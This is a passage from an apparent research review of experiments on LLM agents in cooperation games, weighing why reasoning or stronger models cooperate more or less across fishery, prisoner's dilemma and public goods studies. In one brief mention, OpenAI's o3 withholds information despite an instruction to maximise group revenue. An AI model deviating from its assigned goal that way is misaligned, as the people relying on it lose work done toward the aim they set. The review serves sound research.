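Gemini's agents punished so often that they made one another poorer, much like o3-mini's agents at high reasoning effort. Claude's improvement is harder to explain, because its agents punished only about four times across all five runs, a rate of 0.06%. The prompt warned agents that others might punish them, and that threat may have been enough. Claude's runs also varied so widely that some of the improvement could be due to chance.

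The donor game shows that copying successful agents doesn't have to destroy cooperation. Unlike the anonymous players in the large groups, a donor can single out someone who has been selfish. Information about others seems to have mattered, because Claude's cooperation grew less when donors could see only one step back. But the agents always interacted in pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether reputation would sustain cooperation in a group of 64.

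### Selection, or a bias in the rewriting?

The differences in the donor game could also arise if Claude tends to make a strategy more generous whenever it rewrites one and GPT-4o tends to make it less generous. Donations would then change over the generations even if survival didn't depend on earnings. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design can't rule this out.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added the missing control, random replacement, in a different setting. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents did arithmetic, and rewritten copies of profitable agents' instructions replaced the instructions of bankrupt agents. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that charged by answer length and ignored mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In the control, it rose from 38%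 to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it is large enough to show why a control is needed.

The agents in this experiment had no memory and knew nothing about the payment rules or bankruptcy, so they could not have chosen to sacrifice accuracy for profit. Selection for short answers reduced accuracy because shorter answers tend to be less accurate. Selection could reduce cooperation in the same way if cooperative agents happened to cost more to run, though Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a social dilemma.

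## Explanations for the conflicting results

The eight groups of experiments differ in much more than how strong the models were.

| Study | Game | Horizon | Can agents talk? | Instructed goal | Meaning of "stronger" | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Shared fishery | Twelve months, end not announced | Yes | Own long-run income | Larger, more capable model | Up |
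| Li and Shirado | Six short games | One-shot, plus one ten-round game | No | None | Reasoning model, or longer chain of thought | Down |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Public goods with sanctions | Fifteen rounds | No | None | Reasoning model, or more effort | Down between models, mixed within one |
| Yadav and colleagues | Sharing information | Twenty rounds | Yes | Group revenue | Higher rating by users | No clear trend |
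| Liu and colleagues | Four dilemmas | Up to 500 rounds | No | Own long-run total | Longer record, or written reasoning | Mostly down |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Four dilemmas, with and without mechanisms | One-shot, or fifteen rounds | Only proposals and votes | Own points | Newer model, or reasoning switched on | Newer: down in one-shot games, up with mediation. Reasoning: little change |
| Affonso | Ten cooperation games | Mostly ten rounds, end known | No | None | Size, generation, or thinking switched on | No consistent direction |
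| Willis and colleagues | Three group dilemmas | Twenty rounds | No | Selfish or collective | Newer model (earlier version only) | Unclear |

Grouping the studies by whether stronger models did better or worse doesn't reveal the cause, because the studies differ in several ways at once. Stronger models did best in the fishery, where agents could talk, had a long-run goal and didn't know when the game would end. They did worst in one-shot games with no conversation and no goal. Comparisons within a single study are more useful for testing the four explanations below.

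### Reasoning brings agents closer to the incentives

Reasoning may simply make an agent better at finding what the rules reward. If so, stronger reasoning would help preserve a fishery, where restraint yields more in the long run, and reduce contributions in a one-shot public goods game, where each player earns more by keeping the money.

*Same Method, Different Task*, a November 2026 paper on simulating societies with language models, predicts that better reasoning will produce more defection where the stated incentives reward defection, and more cooperation where they reward cooperation. It argues that models learned from text about other people's gains and losses, so they have no interests of their own and act on the payoffs in the prompt. It adds that the opposite result would count against this view. Its own experiment couldn't test the prediction, because no agent's choice affected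 any other agent.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied the incentives for five agents playing prisoner's dilemmas in changing pairs. A player who cooperated lost 1 point, and the partner gained 5. Some prompts specified a final round, while others described an endless game. In some groups, each agent also posted a public comment on its partner's move. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own long-run points.

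A selfish player has reason to cooperate only if the game has no known end and future partners can learn about a defection. If everyone permanently refuses to cooperate with reported defectors (grim trigger), a cooperator earns 4 points a round, while a defector earns 5 once and then nothing. If each round is worth γ times the one before, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when γ ≥ 0.2. Zhu and colleagues set γ at 0.99.

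These are the percentages of cooperative choices, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Known end, no gossip | Known end, gossip | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not thinking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23 | 84 | 91 | 95 |
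| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 4 | 5 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

o4-mini and the thinking version of DeepSeek behaved almost exactly as the theory recommends. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives, while ordinary chat models sometimes cooperate when it doesn't benefit them. In this game, though, the evidence for the claim about chat models comes almost entirely from GPT-4o mini. The comparison between groups is also doubtful, because Zhu and colleagues classify Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct as reasoning models, although "Instruct" usually marks a version without extended reasoning.

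DeepSeek-V3.1 is the only model tested both with and without thinking. Thinking raised its cooperation from 68% to 100% when cooperation could be advantageous, and made no real difference otherwise because the model already defected without it. In a related game in which only one member of each pair could give, the increase was smaller, from 94% to 100%.

The prompts also strongly encouraged this behavior. They could advise the model to use backward induction in games with a known end, and the explanations that Zhu and colleagues quote use the same technical vocabulary. The study therefore shows that a reasoning model can follow an incentive when the prompt makes it explicit, but not that it would look for one unprompted.

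Results from other studies that varied reasoning within one model fit the prediction only in part:

| Model and game | Best play for a selfish agent | Change in cooperation with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, one-shot games (Li and Shirado) | Defect | Large fall |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one-shot games (Li and Shirado) | Defect | Small fall |
| Gemini 3 Flash, one-shot games (Tewolde and colleagues) | Defect | None, since it already defected |
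| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, energy reserve (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | Hold back, if patient | Large rise |
| GPT-5.4-mini and Grok-4.3, energy reserve (same study) | Hold back, if patient | No clear change |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten rounds (Affonso) | Depends on the partner | No clear change |
| Seven open models, long games (Liu and colleagues) | Depends on the partner | Mostly a fall |

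More reasoning lowered cooperation or left it near zero when defection was the best choice whatever the others did. Results were mixed when the best choice depended on patience or on the partner. These mixed results don't always contradict the prediction that reasoning moves agents toward the choice that is best for them, since an agent that expects constant defection should defect too. But this explanation also requires an account of how reasoning changes what agents expect of each other.

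In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's o3 withheld information despite an instruction to maximise group revenue. This result should count against this explanation, unless the revenue board led o3 to treat the task as a competition.

The explanation also requires an extra assumption in studies that don't assign the model a goal, such as Li and Shirado's, because a payoff table doesn't specify whose points the model should maximise.

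When models did have a selfish goal, self-interest seems to have driven their cooperation as well as their defection. Kundu and colleagues used another model to label the reasons models gave in their experiment on similar partners. The models cited their own payoff at every similarity level and rarely mentioned total welfare. The argument that similar players will reach the same decision became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of explanations.

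### Weak models miscalculate, middling ones help, strong ones calculate

A second explanation is that models behave as they do for different reasons at different levels of ability. Weak models empty the lake because they don't work out the consequences. Moderately capable models cooperate because their developers trained them to be helpful. Strong models work out the payoffs and defect when defecting earns them more.

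This explanation would reconcile the fishery results with those from the one-shot games, since GPT-4o was among the strongest models in the fishery but is middling by later standards. It also fits GPT-4o mini's cooperation in games with a known end and the near-universal defection of the newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested.

The account of the middle stage is doubtful. *Same Method, Different Task* cites work by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, who searched the internals of Llama-3-8B for what makes it cooperate against its own interest. They found this tendency in the version trained only to predict text, and it was weaker in the version tuned to follow instructions. Models may therefore pick up the habit from human writing, and later training may weaken it. The evidence covers only one pair of models in one game.

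Recent models don't always act on their calculations either. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave each of six players 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ended below 120 units, everyone lost their remaining units with probability p.

An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves a player with 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when

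20 > 40(1 − p),

or p above 0.5. At p = 0, contributing is a pure loss and helps nobody.

Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five contributed even when there was no risk. Removing words such as "must" and "disaster" from the prompt barely changed this. Adding a sentence that only the player's own final payoff mattered had a much larger effect. The table gives the average total contribution per player, using the neutral wording throughout:

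| Risk and goal | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-235B | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk, no goal | 18.0 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 18.1 | 39.8 |
| No risk, own payoff | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 36.7 |
| 10% risk, own payoff | 19.8 | 20.2 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 36.7 |
| 90% risk, own payoff | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 38.7 |

Only Luna went from contributing little at low risk to an equal share at high risk. Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly gave the right answer when Huynh and colleagues asked in a separate call which plan paid more, but under the original prompt their contributions hardly changed with the risk. A very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything. Caution can't explain paying when there is no risk, or Grok's habit of adding units after the pool was already safe. (The prompt didn't show the running total, so Grok may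 have lost count.)

Several of these models seem to default to an even split. *Same Method, Different Task* reports a similar example. Agents had to take an average of 13.75 units per period from a shared store to cover their costs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents took 13.4 on average, and 13 of 60 went bankrupt.

Huynh and colleagues did not vary reasoning, and they used non-reasoning versions of Qwen and Grok. Their results show that a recent model can still follow a default, but not whether longer reasoning would replace that default with a calculation.

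Better evidence against the final stage comes from models that understood the payoffs and helped anyway, as Claude Fable 5 did with Malenfant's scripted partners. A strong model's ability to calculate payoffs doesn't determine how it acts on them.

### The developer's training sets the disposition

A third explanation is that a model's willingness to cooperate depends mainly on how its developer trained it, and that reasoning has a secondary effect. This would explain why models with similar strategic skill differed widely in how much they cooperated in Affonso's survey, and why Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed in Malenfant's experiment.

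*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) also tests this, using a simulation called MoralSim. Nine models played repeated two-player prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, first in a neutral version and then in stories where cooperating was the ethical choice. In one story, business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings honestly. In the others, rival companies could violate users' privacy or make a cleaning product that harmed the environment. The prompts gave no goal, and the agents couldn't talk. Their opponents were programs that always cooperated or always defected.

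| Model | Cooperation, neutral version | Cooperation, moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.0% | 7.9% |

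The moral stories raised cooperation in all nine models, though they didn't change which action had the higher payoff. The increase averaged 29 percentage points for the six ordinary models and 16 for the three reasoning models, so reasoning may make a model less responsive to a moral cue. But the gap could also be due to differences between developers. DeepSeek's ordinary and reasoning models were only 7 points apart in the moral stories, while its ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3, was 45 points below GPT-4o, another ordinary model.

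OpenAI's models, by contrast, cooperated equally often in the neutral version, and o3-mini cooperated less than GPT-4o, by 21 points, only in the moral stories. If o3-mini were simply more selfish, it should have cooperated less in the neutral version too. The two models also differ in size and training, so the gap isn't clearly due to reasoning.

Most of the models cooperated most in the contract story. Backmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because the contract was between partners, while the other two stories involved competitors.

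*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about training. It compared some models with "ablated" variants built from the same base, and the variants followed systematically different paths of cooperation. Changing a model after its initial training can therefore change how a group behaves, even when the developer and underlying model stay the same. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning of Mistral-7B also supports this conclusion.

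The choice of developer doesn't easily explain differences within one company. OpenAI's models varied widely in Affonso's survey, and Avalon-M1-Mini's contributions swung up and down within a single training run, so "the developer" is only a label for a series of training choices.

Switching on reasoning ended Qwen3-30B's cooperation in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma but barely changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so reasoning is not always secondary to training. The two causes are hard to rank because training apparently affects both how a model behaves without reasoning and what its reasoning leads it to do.

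### The experiments themselves

The results could also conflict because researchers built their tests differently. In Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials. In the neutral version of MoralSim, it cooperated 20% of the time. Neither study gave it a goal. Half of its MoralSim opponents always defected, but a player that copied its opponent's last move would still have cooperated about half the time. The gap between GPT-4o's two cooperation rates is as large as most of the effects that researchers attribute to reasoning.

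Small changes in phrasing probably don't explain the conflicting results. Backmann and colleagues rewrote two of their scenarios three ways each, and the cooperation scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by an average of 1.8 points. The story and the opponents affected the scores far more. Other models can be more sensitive to such changes, as Bin Tareaf found by swapping the order of two options.

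The goal a prompt gives a model can greatly affect its behavior, as it did in the collective-risk game when there was no risk. This may partly explain why newer models defected in studies that gave them a selfish goal, while older models were generous in studies that did not.

Familiarity with the prisoner's dilemma may also affect the results, since models have read many explanations of it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people whose cooperation fell from 56.1% with a fixed partner to 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the models didn't show this drop, and several kept cooperating by default. Neither renaming the choices "blue" and "yellow" nor adding instructions meant to discourage explicit game theory eliminated the difference between models and people. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the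 difference, although a model could still recognise the payoffs under new labels.

Comparing mismatched models is a more serious weakness. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* describes a game in which a group must pay into a project for some time before it returns anything. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents free-rode and got stuck, while groups of Llama3-8B agents reached the profitable stage. The paper treats Qwen as the model with high reasoning ability and Llama as the intuitive one, and concludes that high intelligence doesn't guarantee collaboration. But these are small, ordinary models from two companies, and they differ in data, training and other ways, so differences between developers explain the result equally well. The paper's finding that specific numerical promises helped more than vague slogans is more useful, because it concerns a change in how the agents communicate.

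Small samples also contribute to the conflicting results. If a model preserves the fishery in five out of five runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 48% to 100%. With five runs per model, a difference of five successes to none is statistically significant (p = 0.008 by Fisher's exact test), but five to three is not (p = 0.44).

Differences in experimental design can't explain all of the conflicting results, though. Qwen3-30B's collapse and the thinking DeepSeek's response to gossip both came from comparisons that kept the model and the payoffs the same. Some effects within studies are too large to dismiss, even though design differences make it hard to compare results across studies.

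### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would take one model and vary its reasoning effort from none to high. It would cross this with three other factors:

- The game is one-shot, lasts a known ten rounds, or continues with a stated probability.
- The prompt gives no goal, tells agents to maximise their own points, or tells them to maximise the group's total.
- Agents either can or cannot talk before they choose.

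With four levels of effort, the design has 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 conditions. If the outcome is whether or not a group cooperates, about 93 groups per condition, or roughly 6,700 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%. Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games, so the cost would be high but not unreasonable.

If reasoning makes agents follow their incentives more closely, more reasoning effort should lower cooperation in one-shot games with a selfish goal and raise it under the group goal, however many rounds are played. In open-ended games with a selfish goal, more effort should help most when agents can talk, since they can then agree on a cooperative plan. A fall in cooperation under the group goal would be strong evidence against this explanation, because withholding a contribution doesn't benefit the group even when an agent doubts its partner.

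The explanation based on levels of ability predicts much the same for a strong model. To test it separately, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with small, medium and large models from one family. If the explanation is right, the medium models should cooperate most in one-shot games with no assigned goal. Testing versions from before and after instruction tuning would show whether helpfulness training causes that peak.

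If developers' training matters most, models from different companies should rank the same on cooperation at every level of reasoning effort, and each model's cooperation should change only slightly as effort rises. If the conflicting results come from the design of the experiments, the effect of effort should shrink or reverse when researchers shuffle the options and replace the textbook game with an unfamiliar story that has the same payoffs. Recording what each agent expects the others to do before it acts would help distinguish agents that defect because they expect defection from agents that would defect anyway.

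Existing studies cover parts of this design. The closest test of reasoning is by Kundu and colleagues, who compared four levels of effort in Gemini 3 Flash, but only in a one-shot game with a selfish goal and ten samples per decision. Zhu and colleagues varied the horizon and communication together, using one matched pair of models and only a selfish goal. Tewolde and colleagues compared Gemini with and without reasoning under several sets of rules. Huynh and colleagues changed only the goal in the prompt and did not vary reasoning. None of the four studies varied both reasoning and the assigned goal in the same experiment, which would best show whether reasoning makes a model selfish or only better at pursuing the goal it has.
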